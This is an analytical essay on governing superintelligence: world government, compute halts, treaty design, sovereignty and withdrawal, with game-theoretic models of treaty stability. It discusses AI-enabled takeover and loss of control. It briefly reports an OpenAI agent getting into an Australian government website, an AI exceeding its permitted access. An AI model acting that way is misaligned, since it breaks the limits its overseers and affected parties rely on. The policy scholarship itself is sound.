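Conquest could be quicker, but nine states have nuclear weapons and could devastate an attacker. A conqueror would need a way to make those weapons useless. Superintelligence might provide one, and with it what researchers call a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other superiority great enough for complete world domination.

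In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first AGI project could gain a large enough advantage to become a world government in practice.

1. **The project controls what its AI obeys.** If developers can align AI at all, they must decide what to align it with. The obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the last word whenever the AI's written rules are unclear or need changing.
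2. **An intelligence explosion gives the project an overwhelming lead.** It might then automate almost the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence.
3. **No other actor checks the project in time.** Other countries do not force it to share the technology, and its own government does not take it over.

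If all three are true, the project at some point decides what happens to everyone else. It could still publish the model or hand it to political leaders, but nobody could force it to do either.

The third premise looks weakest, because a leader would have to keep its advantage secret or secure while others had strong reasons to take it away. Rivals could steal the model, sabotage the data centres, threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. Caplan doubted that, given modern communications, a first mover could monopolise a breakthrough for long enough to reorder world politics. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not become a world government. The American lead in AI is much shorter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if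 the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

However, the value of a six-month lead depends on the second premise. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If the research output of their AI systems doubles every six months, the leader has twice the follower's output. If it doubles every month, the leader has 64 times as much, and if it doubles every two weeks, about 8,000 times as much. The atomic bomb gave its owners no comparable advantage, because having one did not speed up the design of the next weapon.

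Whether the first project could take over may depend on how many new chips it needs. An intelligence explosion that required many of them would give the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea time to object and supplies to withhold, but one that ran on existing data centres would not. Nobody yet knows which is more likely, so a takeover by the first project is a serious possibility but far from certain.

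### Governing a project that might become a government

A private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its own government has far more force and can take it over. MacAskill and Hadshar would still prefer the first project to be government-led from the start. A company's AI might be controlled by its chief executive, who could outwit the board or collude with it, and a government that stepped in late would act hastily and without allies.

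They would also prefer several governments to one, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could resist. But a coalition is harder for outsiders to restrain than a single state, since it has a larger combined army and may include the whole chip supply chain. A multilateral project is therefore more likely to dominate those outside it, even though tyranny within it is less likely.

The proposed coalition consists of democracies, partly because the United States would refuse to hand so much power to a global body. Another reason is that authoritarian rule has less support in the countries most likely to join. In a survey in 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the likely member countries.

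Their third reason is less convincing. They argue that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This may be a fair way to measure the diversity of moral views, but as a measure of who has a say, it makes the exclusion of more than seven billion people seem minor.

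Each member's votes would be fixed, so that none could seize power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Votes would also be weighted, because otherwise about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed weights could become very unfair as populations change, which is one reason to make the arrangement temporary and renegotiate it after a set number of years. MacAskill and Hadshar would also give outsiders the kind of benefits and promises that the Intelsat plan offers, since a country that expects a foreign project to rule it may attack, or cut corners on safety to catch up. They hold all these conclusions weakly and do not claim that the possibility of a world government settles the design by itself.

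### The case for one decision-maker

Bostrom argues that every kind of singleton has the benefit of being able to solve global coordination problems. Independent powers can end up in arms races that none of them wants. Competition can also change whole societies in ways that almost nobody would have chosen, and Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of agriculture as an example. But Assadi writes that strong coordination between several powers, or a world in which defence is much easier than attack, could stop such pressures as well as a world government could.

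Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* adds a more alarming reason. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Banning physics research there would fail sooner or later, because scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. Even strict surveillance might come too late to save many cities.

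The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing grave crimes, no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

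The remedy depends on who would use the technology. If an AI model let almost anyone design a deadly pathogen, every state would need policing good enough to catch people before they acted. Bostrom pictures a population that wears cameras and microphones around the neck, with AI screening the recordings and officers intervening. He calculates that this would cost 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1% of world output. If the danger came from states with a strong incentive to strike first, domestic surveillance would not help, and the world would need an authority able to restrain governments.

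Bostrom argues that waiting until the danger is obvious may not work, because a harmful discovery could spread within days, while a surveillance system takes years to build and an international agreement can take decades. He considers building the capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of oppression that a later ruler would only need to switch on.

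The case for a single authority depends on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Bostrom treats as an open question. He says little about the drawbacks of such an authority and gives no overall verdict. His argument supports giving a world body the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. This is less than a full world government, because such a body could leave taxes, schools and most laws to states.

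### Tyranny without an outside world

Caplan asks how anyone would get rid of a single world authority if it turned out to be bad. Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the worst of them did not last long. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, because the new leaders were unwilling to keep accepting the consequences of that brutality. He thinks economic failure did not cause these changes, since both regimes were secure while millions starved.

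Caplan thinks the outside world was probably the most important reason that successors became more moderate. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off to protect its future leaders from such comparisons, but it would then fall behind other countries and might become easy to conquer. A world government would have no freer neighbour to inspire reform and no rival to overtake it, so it could stagnate safely. Caplan therefore fears that a universal despotism could last, although Kant expected one to fall apart.

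He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and 25% if only one remained.

These are guesses, as Caplan says, and they do not fit the rest of his chapter very well. They imply at most a 20% chance that the number of countries falls to one, since a higher chance would push his overall figure above 5%. Yet he writes that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If he thinks it more likely than not, his overall figure should be above 12.5%. The useful part is the comparison between his estimates, which make permanent tyranny 250 times more likely if all countries merge into one than if they stay separate.

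Bostrom largely accepts that a singleton concentrates risk in a single system and removes the invasions, emigration and foreign examples that limit the damage a bad state can do. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies under its rule, though this would help only while the singleton stayed good. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving abroad, and that voters, who already know too little about national politics, would know even less about a world government.

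Caplan summarised his chapter on his blog at Econlib (2005), and a reader, Herb Kahler, replied that would-be despots usually justify emergency powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, which a world government would not have. Kahler also argued that a world order would arise sooner or later, so a planned constitution was safer than an empire that emerged by accident. His point about foreign enemies has some merit, but a ruler could point to rebels or terrorists instead. An authority created to prevent an AI catastrophe would have a stronger excuse, because it could describe any opponent as a threat to human survival.

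Advanced AI would strengthen Caplan's case in one respect. He worried about drugs, brain scans and life extension because each might help a regime keep its leadership loyal from one generation to the next. An AI system that reliably enforced a ruler's instructions would do this more directly, since it would not age or become disloyal. It could also replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal to obey has often brought rulers down. A single country could then remain a tyranny indefinitely unless others intervened, which makes the survival of independent countries more important.

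Tyranny would also be bad for AI safety. Caplan recalls that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence of Hitler's plan to invade, and notes that people under such regimes are afraid to report bad news. Engineers who feared punishment might likewise hide signs that an AI system might be dangerous. But totalitarian governments have been good at goals that need only force and resources, such as building the Soviet atomic bomb. A world dictatorship might manage to enforce a ban on superintelligence, but it would be a poor judge of when it was safe to lift it.

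### Whether a halt concentrates power

Measures well short of world government could also help create a permanent authoritarian regime. Critics of strict compute controls, including a specialist who advised the US government on chip exports, argue that whoever ran such controls would have great power over a resource that everyone needs. AI chips are harder to control without invading privacy than uranium, to which supporters often compare them. Uranium is used in bulk only for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track it without monitoring the people who use the electricity. Chips have countless legitimate uses, and the critics know of no technical method that would reliably identify dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy. They accept some export controls and customer checks, but think that severe controls, introduced while democracy is weakening in many countries, could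 do more harm than the AI they were meant to stop.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is a good test case because it is severe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and restricts research towards superintelligence. Groups of more than 16 advanced chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities. Governments would also track the people able to do the banned research, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. The halt could last for decades.

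Such limits would not affect ordinary computer users at first. But if research continued and the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, the 16-chip limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly to avoid having to monitor consumer computers, but inspectors would then have to monitor more scientists.

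They concede that governments could abuse these powers but say having no agreement is far more dangerous. A private company would otherwise probably build superintelligence, perhaps with government agencies, and between one and ten people might control it. An aligned superintelligence could give them power that nobody else could challenge. The agreement would prevent this for as long as it lasted and give time to create better institutions.

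An earlier work from the same institute, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* by Scher and Peter Barnett, is less one-sided. It rates the risk of "bad lock-in", in which harmful values or conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent. The last column of the table gives its ratings.

| Arrangement | Who might seize lasting control | What could still stop them | Risk of bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
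| Private firms with light regulation | A chief executive or a few owners | Their own government and rival firms | Medium |
| US national project | A president or a small group of officials | Congress, the courts and foreign powers | High |
| Rival programmes that threaten sabotage | The leaders of a programme that breaks through | Sabotage by the others | Medium |
| Monitored international halt | The governments that run the controls | Each other, other states and national courts | Medium |
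| World government | Whoever captures it | Safeguards inside the government | Not rated |

On the coarse scale used for these ratings, a halt is safer than an American race for dominance but no safer than light regulation. Barnett and Scher do not expect light regulation to last, because they expect governments to take more control as AI gains military value. If light regulation usually ends in a national project, the later claim about the default path becomes more plausible.

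A halt also postpones the moment when someone controls superintelligence, so a fair comparison has to include the risk after the halt ends. Suppose unrestrained development carries a 20% risk of permanent authoritarian rule, and the institutions that enforce a halt create a 5% risk of the same outcome. If the world then builds superintelligence with a remaining risk of 10%, the total risk with a halt is 5% plus 10% of the other 95%, or 14.5%. But if the delay reduces the later risk only to 18%, the total is about 22%, which is higher than without a halt. With these illustrative numbers, the later risk must fall below about 16% before a halt makes permanent tyranny less likely. A halt could still be worthwhile for other reasons, above all to avoid losing control of AI.

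The halt differs from a world government in a way that matters for Caplan's argument. The coalition could forbid certain AI work, but its members would keep their own armies, courts and elections, and people could still move between countries. The worst case is probably a bargain between Washington and Beijing to use the controls against everyone else. They would start as the only members of the council that runs the agreement, and they could decide whom to admit. Their rivalry would make such a bargain harder to sustain, but it would also make the halt harder to agree on.

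### Safeguards and how they fail

Bostrom and Scher and colleagues would all limit the authority to a narrow task. An agency that may only inspect large groups of chips has no legal basis for censoring newspapers. But its task can grow for good technical reasons. Scher and colleagues expect that research restrictions might have to cover new approaches to AI, and better algorithms would bring smaller computers under the rules. Caplan's imaginary environmental agency expanded in a similar way. Requiring national parliaments to approve every extension would slow this growth but could leave a dangerous new method unregulated for years.

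Another safeguard is to divide control among several keyholders. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that needs permission from several independent parties and shows each official only the information needed for a particular decision. Requiring more permissions makes abuse less likely but makes it more likely that a necessary action will be blocked. For example, if three keyholders decide independently, and each has a 20% chance of agreeing to an abuse and a 20% chance of wrongly blocking a necessary action, then requiring all three to agree cuts the chance of abuse to 0.8% but raises the chance of a wrongful block to about 49%.

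| Permissions needed | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a necessary action fails |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Any two | 10.4% | 10.4% |

The table assumes that the keyholders fail independently. If the same crisis or ideology influenced all three, the chance of abuse could approach 20% under either rule. Three governments with similar politics therefore protect less against abuse than three independent ones. Rivals such as the United States and China protect more against abuse but are more likely to deadlock.

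Expiry dates are meant to stop a temporary authority from becoming permanent. MacAskill and Hadshar's interim arrangement would end after a fixed period, by which time AI might help people design something better. But a project with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the date, and nobody would be strong enough to enforce it. The commitment is most credible if the members renegotiate before any of them has such an advantage, though that is also when they know least about what they need.

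If a halt on AI development had a fixed end date, that date could arrive before researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, and the race would resume. Scher and colleagues would instead end the halt once certain conditions are met, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research and an established consensus that the methods work. If the governments that run the controls also judge whether these conditions have been met, they would be deciding whether to give up their own power.

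## What states would give up

Even a treaty that left states their armies, courts and elections would take some decisions away from governments. The effect on sovereignty would depend largely on which decisions those were, because sovereignty has several parts and a state can lose one while keeping or even strengthening another.

### The parts of sovereignty

*Rethinking the sovereign state model* (Krasner, 2001) distinguishes four meanings of sovereignty. Interdependence sovereignty is a state's ability to control what crosses its borders. Domestic sovereignty is a government's authority inside its country and its power to make that authority effective. Vattelian sovereignty, named after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is freedom from any outside authority. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which brings the right to sign treaties.

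Krasner calls sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together". During the Cold War, other states recognised the countries of eastern Europe and signed treaties with them, although the Soviet Union controlled much of their politics. European Union members used their treaty-making rights to set up a court whose rulings bind them.

Both sides of the AI dispute can appeal to sovereignty. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026, Australia failed to control what crossed its border, though no foreign body had claimed authority over the country. International inspectors would claim such authority, but they might also help keep rogue agents out. A government that admits inspectors gives up some Vattelian sovereignty (freedom from outside authority) in the hope of regaining some interdependence sovereignty (control over what crosses its borders).

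The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal call what a state gives up "sovereignty costs". These range from a different outcome on a single issue, to the loss of authority over a whole area of policy, to deeper encroachments. Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, considers the lower end too broad, because it would make every effective international law a sovereignty cost. On Hathaway's view, a state gives up little or no sovereignty by joining a treaty that gives no authority to an outside body. But a government that promised to stop all training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and enforced the promise itself, would still sacrifice a great deal of money and military potential, even though no foreign official would decide anything.

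### Delegation and pooling

In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) describe two ways states share authority. Under delegation, states let an independent body act for them, but that body may pursue its own agenda. Under pooling, states decide together, and the others can outvote a state on something it cares about.

Hooghe and Marks scored 72 international organisations for 2010 on how much authority members had given to staff and how far they had given up national vetoes, and found almost no correlation between the two (*r* = 0.02). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets safety rules for shipping, decides by simple majority but gives its staff little authority. The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, has a strong secretariat that can take members to court, but its members keep their vetoes. An AI agency could likewise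 combine powerful inspectors with national vetoes, or majority voting with a weak staff.

Organisations with many members tend to delegate more authority and to pool more of it through majority voting. Those with wide responsibilities delegate more but pool less, because governments keep their vetoes when decisions could affect many areas of domestic politics. If this holds for AI, states would accept majority votes more readily in a body that deals only with very large training runs than in one that covers AI in general. But the data compare organisations at a single point in time, so they cannot show what governments do when an existing body's remit grows.

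### A ladder of obligations

Proposals for international control range from a duty to report incidents to a power to act against countries that never joined. At each step down the table, national governments lose control of a more important decision.

| Obligation | What a state no longer decides alone | Delegation or pooling | Closest precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Whether to keep a serious incident or a large training run secret | Neither, or very little | Notification of nuclear accidents |
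| Common tests | What a model must pass before release | Pooling | IMO safety rules |
| Inspection | Who enters its data centres, and when | Delegation | IAEA safeguards and chemical weapons inspections |
| Approval of large training runs | Whether a domestic developer may begin | Either | EU merger control and EU majority voting |
| Shared power to shut down data centres | Whether its machines keep running | Pooling | Dual-key nuclear missiles |
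| Enforcement against non-members | Whom it trades with | Pooling | Montreal Protocol trade bans and binding Security Council decisions |

**Reporting.** Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention that requires them to report nuclear accidents whose fallout could reach other countries. A similar arrangement for AI could begin informally. Abbott and Biersteker (2024) use the term "soft pooling" for collective decisions, such as those of the G7 and G20, that bind governments politically but not legally. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is about as binding as these decisions.

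If states agreed to common AI tests, each government could still run the tests itself, but it would share decisions about what they cover and what counts as a pass. AI tests go out of date quickly, and a new rule that every parliament had to ratify would be obsolete before it took effect. Since 1972, the International Maritime Organization has routinely avoided this delay by treating members as having accepted a new rule unless they object by a deadline.

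**Inspection.** Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check the declarations. Iraq nevertheless ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look beyond declared material, take environmental samples and in some cases arrive with two hours' notice. Each state chooses whether to accept it.

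The Chemical Weapons Convention's terms go further. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and limit where the inspectors go, which is known as managed access. But in the convention's first quarter-century no member demanded such an inspection, and American law allows the president to refuse one on grounds of national security. The convention therefore shows that governments will agree to very intrusive inspection, but it provides much less evidence about whether they would tolerate it in practice.

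**Approval of large training runs.** A state could no longer authorise its own companies' large training runs by itself. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the coalition would have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned. The European Commission has a comparable power over large mergers. In 2001 it blocked the merger of General Electric and Honeywell, two American companies, after the American authorities had cleared it.

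Governments could also keep the decision for themselves and vote. Most EU laws pass if 55% of the member states, with at least 65% of the population, are in favour. In 2015 the members outvoted Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and the Czech Republic on a plan to distribute asylum seekers. Hungary took in nobody under the plan, and in 2020 the EU's court ruled that it had broken the law. So states accept majority votes on sensitive matters, but those outvoted may not comply. A government that let a forbidden training run go ahead could do far more damage than Hungary's refusal did before a court ruled against it.

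The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows how members of an AI agreement might change a compute limit as algorithms improve. Hathaway explains that two thirds of the protocol's members can tighten the controls on harmful substances, and that the new controls bind even the members that voted against them.

Central coordination could require states to share the power to shut down their data centres, which has little precedent. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted American Thor missiles that could be launched only if a British and an American officer both turned a key, so either country could prevent their use. That arrangement covered a few dozen weapons and was between close allies. Data centres also run systems for banks and hospitals, so a foreign government that could switch them off would have power over much of a country's daily life. States would probably insist on a switch that affected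 only large training runs, if engineers could build one.

**Enforcement against non-members.** Members would lose some freedom to choose their trading partners, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did when they agreed not to trade controlled substances with non-members. Non-members would lose more, because under the draft by Scher and colleagues only parties could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Non-members would have to obey a rule they had never accepted, which Krasner would class as coercion or imposition rather than a contract between states.

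The UN Security Council already has the legal power to order a state to restrict a national programme, since its decisions can bind every UN member. In 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which Iran regarded as its right under the NPT, and Iran refused. The council could not give the United States or China such an order, because either could veto it.

### Whether giving up a part protects the rest

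Supporters of international limits argue that a government can protect its sovereignty by giving up some of it. A state that lost control of AI might soon be unable to govern, and one that relied on another country's AI would govern only as far as the supplier allowed. Hathaway argues more generally that delegation often lets states do things they could not do alone, which increases their authority in the long run.

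A rough calculation shows what the argument needs. Suppose a treaty certainly costs a state a fraction *c* of its sovereignty and lowers the chance of losing all of it from *p* to *q*. On average the state keeps (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) with the treaty and 1 − *p* without it, so the treaty is worth joining if

*c* < (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

If the treaty lowers the risk from 10% to 5%, a state should accept a loss of up to about 5% of its sovereignty. If it lowers the risk only to 9%, the limit is about 1%. Nobody can measure sovereignty like this, but the formula helps explain who signed the call for control in September 2026. For a country with no large training runs, *c* is close to zero, so almost any reduction in risk is worth having. For the United States, *c* is much larger, and a government that doubts the danger will also think *p* is small.

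The argument works better for loss of control than for dependence. A French government commission warned in 2024 that France's lag in AI undermines its sovereignty and creates "a one-way dependence on other countries" (quoted by Srivastava and Bullock). A cap on training would not end that dependence. It would stop France from catching up by building larger models, and it could protect the position of today's suppliers while it lasted. A country that mainly fears dependence would want the treaty to guarantee access to foreign models, or would want a programme of its own.

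The burdens would also be unequal, as they are under the NPT. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises choose which of their civilian sites the IAEA may inspect, while the other members have to declare all their nuclear material. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would bear the largest material losses, and the United States would give up its lead. But the two would be the only initial members of the governing council, so they would share authority equally, and the other states would have to accept its decisions without a vote.

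Most of those countries would have signed voluntarily, but consent means less when refusing would seriously harm a state. Hathaway cites the political scientist Lloyd Gruber, who argues that Mexico joined the North American Free Trade Agreement because a deal between only the United States and Canada would have left it worse off than no deal. A treaty that denied advanced chips to outsiders would put many countries in Mexico's position.

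Military sites are a harder problem for the great powers. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases for years under the New START treaty, but they were there to count missiles and warheads. In a data centre the secret is what the chips are computing, and the same building may serve an intelligence agency and a bank. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information. Governments also have reason to suspect the inspectors themselves, since newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government. Managed access would help, but a government could hide a violation in any room it closed to inspectors.

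The European Court of Justice is the standard example of a limited power that grew. In the 1960s it ruled that European law overrides national law and that citizens can rely on it in national courts, although the founding treaty provided for neither. Hathaway replies that governments creating such institutions often want them to develop. States that stay in may approve of the result, or think the benefits are worth the loss.

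The Additional Protocol is more reassuring, because the IAEA gained its new rights only in states that agreed to them. An AI treaty could likewise apply any new kind of power only in states that accept it, and leave adjustments such as a lower compute limit to a two-thirds vote. Some of the danger would remain, since each lower limit would bring more computers under the agency's control.

### The right to leave

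If a treaty turns out badly, a member can try to withdraw. Hathaway treats the right to withdraw as the main reason that delegation and sovereignty are compatible, since an outside body controls a state only as long as the state agrees. The right matters most when governments change. By Hathaway's count, the 187 states with constitutions adopted 261 entirely new ones between 1960 and 2007. A halt on AI lasting several decades would bind many governments that had no part in negotiating it.

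Helfer (2005) notes in *Exiting Treaties* that withdrawal clauses are widespread. The UN Charter is a rare treaty without one, and international law presumes that states cannot leave such a treaty. Where a clause exists, the departing state must still act in good faith and give reasonable notice. It remains responsible for its earlier violations and normally cannot drop one part of the treaty and keep the rest, as Helfer (2010) explains in *Exiting Custom*. Under an AI treaty, for example, a country could not expel the inspectors and keep its access to chips.

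In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how a cap on training compute should end. Finke surveyed nine agreements on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the 1922 treaty that limited warships. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses cover states that want to leave early.

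States have used those withdrawal clauses less often than one might expect. Japan gave notice under the warship treaty in 1934, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Paris Agreement twice. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Moscow had violated it. Low rates of withdrawal are therefore weak evidence that members comply.

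Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the condition is met only when the dangers have really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** members keep a plausible way out if their view of the risks changes.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

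The list is in Finke's order of importance, which assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. No candidate condition for ending the limits does well on everything. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but may come too early, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is the most accurate condition, but experts may disagree about when there has been enough. A period without AI incidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.

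Finke therefore recommends applying the limits at once, for a fixed term of five years, and settling the conditions for relaxing them later. The members would set up a new organisation to propose these conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them by the end of the term, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

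This plan gives governments time to learn before they commit, but it favours any government that wants the limits to end, because that government could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that the approval of a chosen group of members might be enough to move to the next phase. That would remove the veto, but the remaining members would have to let others decide when frontier training may resume.

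Members could also leave during the term if extraordinary events required it, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on how quickly a country outside the treaty could build a data centre once it had enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010).

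The other members might want a notice period much longer than four months. If the departing state were the United States or China, it would already have the data centres, and it could spend those four months preparing to start a training run on the day its notice expired. A longer period would better protect the remaining members from a powerful state that leaves, but it would also delay any member that needed to leave in response to a rival that never joined.

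Easy exit also makes joining less risky, because a government can leave if others cheat or if the dangers prove smaller than it feared. But it gives members less reason to rely on each other's promises. Guzman (2003) describes how states make promises credible by increasing the consequences of breaking them, for instance through monitoring and compulsory dispute settlement. These tools do little against a state that can legally withdraw first and then do what the treaty forbade. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Many NPT members still do not recognise that withdrawal as valid.

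Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. A treaty that included every capable state could then set strict limits on withdrawal, but those states have the most to lose from being unable to leave and are the most likely to demand a right to withdraw before they sign.

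## Whether states would join a treaty and keep to it

No court can make a sovereign state join a treaty, and a state that joins may be able to leave. An agreement to limit AI would therefore have to be self-enforcing: each member must be better off inside than outside, and none can gain by cheating. Economists have studied this problem mostly for pollution, where every country benefits from cleaner air whether or not it has paid for it.

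### A small model of a treaty

The economist Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) presents a model in which, in its simplest form, a state that holds back loses *c* and gives every state, including itself, a benefit *b*. For AI, *c* would be the income and military advantage that a government gives up by halting its largest training runs, and *b* the resulting drop in each state's risk. Since *b* is smaller than *c*, no state holds back alone. If all *N* capable states held back, each would gain *Nb* − *c*.

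Suppose *k* states sign a treaty and decide together whether to exercise restraint. Each gets *kb* − *c* from restraint and nothing from abandoning it, so they choose restraint only if *k* is greater than *c/b*. A treaty with the smallest whole number of members above *c/b* is stable. If one member left, the others would no longer gain from restraint and would abandon it, so the member that left would lose all it had gained from the treaty. A larger treaty is unstable, because a member that leaves saves *c* and loses only *b* while the others continue. States outside the treaty don't join for the same reason.

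With *c* set to 10, the model gives these results:

| Capable states | *b* | *c/b* | Stable membership | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Share of the possible total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.7 | 2 | 2 | – | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | – | 100% |
| 20 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.6 | 16.7 | 17 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 85% |

Two or three AI powers can sustain full restraint. If the capability spreads to twenty states and *b*, the benefit each state gets from one state's restraint, stays at 4, three states still sign and the other seventeen benefit without restraining themselves. But *b* would probably fall, because one state's restraint removes a smaller share of the danger when there are many developers. With *b* at 0.6, seventeen states join but gain almost nothing. In Barrett's model, nearly every state joins only when there is little to gain. In one of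 his examples, the cost is 149 and the benefit is 1, and 150 countries can all cooperate, but each ends up only 1 better off.

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they can threaten to retaliate against violators, but this can hold a larger group together only if the threat is credible. A vow by every member to abandon restraint forever after a single violation would deter cheating if it were believed. Governments have little reason to believe it, because the members would do better to forgive the violator and start again. Barrett therefore asked how many states could punish a violator without wanting to let it off. The limit is 1 + *c/b*, which is three whole states when *b* is 4, because a larger group loses too much by suspending its own restraint.

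For AI this is an argument for negotiating while few states are capable, since each new one adds a potential free rider.

The size of the stable coalition depends on the formulas assumed for costs and benefits. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) cites a finding that at most four countries join when both formulas are quadratic, however many countries there are. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, did not assume specific formulas and found that stable coalitions can be large even when the gains are large. Nobody knows the right formulas for AI, so I would not rely on any particular number of members.

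A state has a reason to stay in a treaty if its departure would bring the treaty down. Negotiators can create this incentive by having the treaty take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified it. Most environmental treaties have such a clause, and *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice) shows why countries tempted to free-ride would still agree to one. An AI treaty could require ratification by both the United States and China. Each would then know that staying out meant no treaty, but each could also block the treaty for everyone else.

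### The prize for a lone defector

In the model, a state that breaks away avoids the burden of restraint and gains nothing more. But a state that secretly kept training AI systems while the others paused might also gain a lasting lead.

Suppose three powers each gain 2 from a treaty, and a secret programme has some chance of giving one of them a decisive lead worth 100 before the others notice. If it fails, the treaty collapses and everyone gets nothing. Cheating is the better choice once the chance of success exceeds 2%. If the lead is worth only 10, the chance has to exceed 20%. A treaty on AI therefore needs faster and surer detection than most treaties have. The lead is also worth less to a government that fears losing control of its own system. If the lead is worth 100 but the government sees an even chance of losing control, and counts that as a loss of 100, its expected gain from cheating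 is zero.

In the model, each state's restraint also adds separately to the total benefit. But the danger from AI may depend on the least careful developer, who could cause a catastrophe even if nineteen states out of twenty showed restraint. Every state's membership would then be decisive, which would give each a stronger reason to stay but would also let a single government that does not care ruin the arrangement.

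Finally, a state may gain more from restraint than it loses. Barrett thinks this was true of banning the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The harm was so large compared with the cost of a ban that every industrial country would have wanted one at home even if no other country had acted. The Montreal Protocol mainly had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. If leaders in Washington and Beijing came to think that superintelligence would probably destroy their own countries, an AI treaty would be easier to achieve for the same reason. Their beliefs about the danger may matter more than how well the treaty is drafted.

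### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States conditionally offered to give up the atomic bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines why the offer failed.

In March 1946 a State Department committee, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The plants would be spread across several countries so that no state would hold all of them if the arrangement broke down. President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted. Baruch changed the proposal so that it would leave mining and refining to private industry, remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters, and promise violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment".

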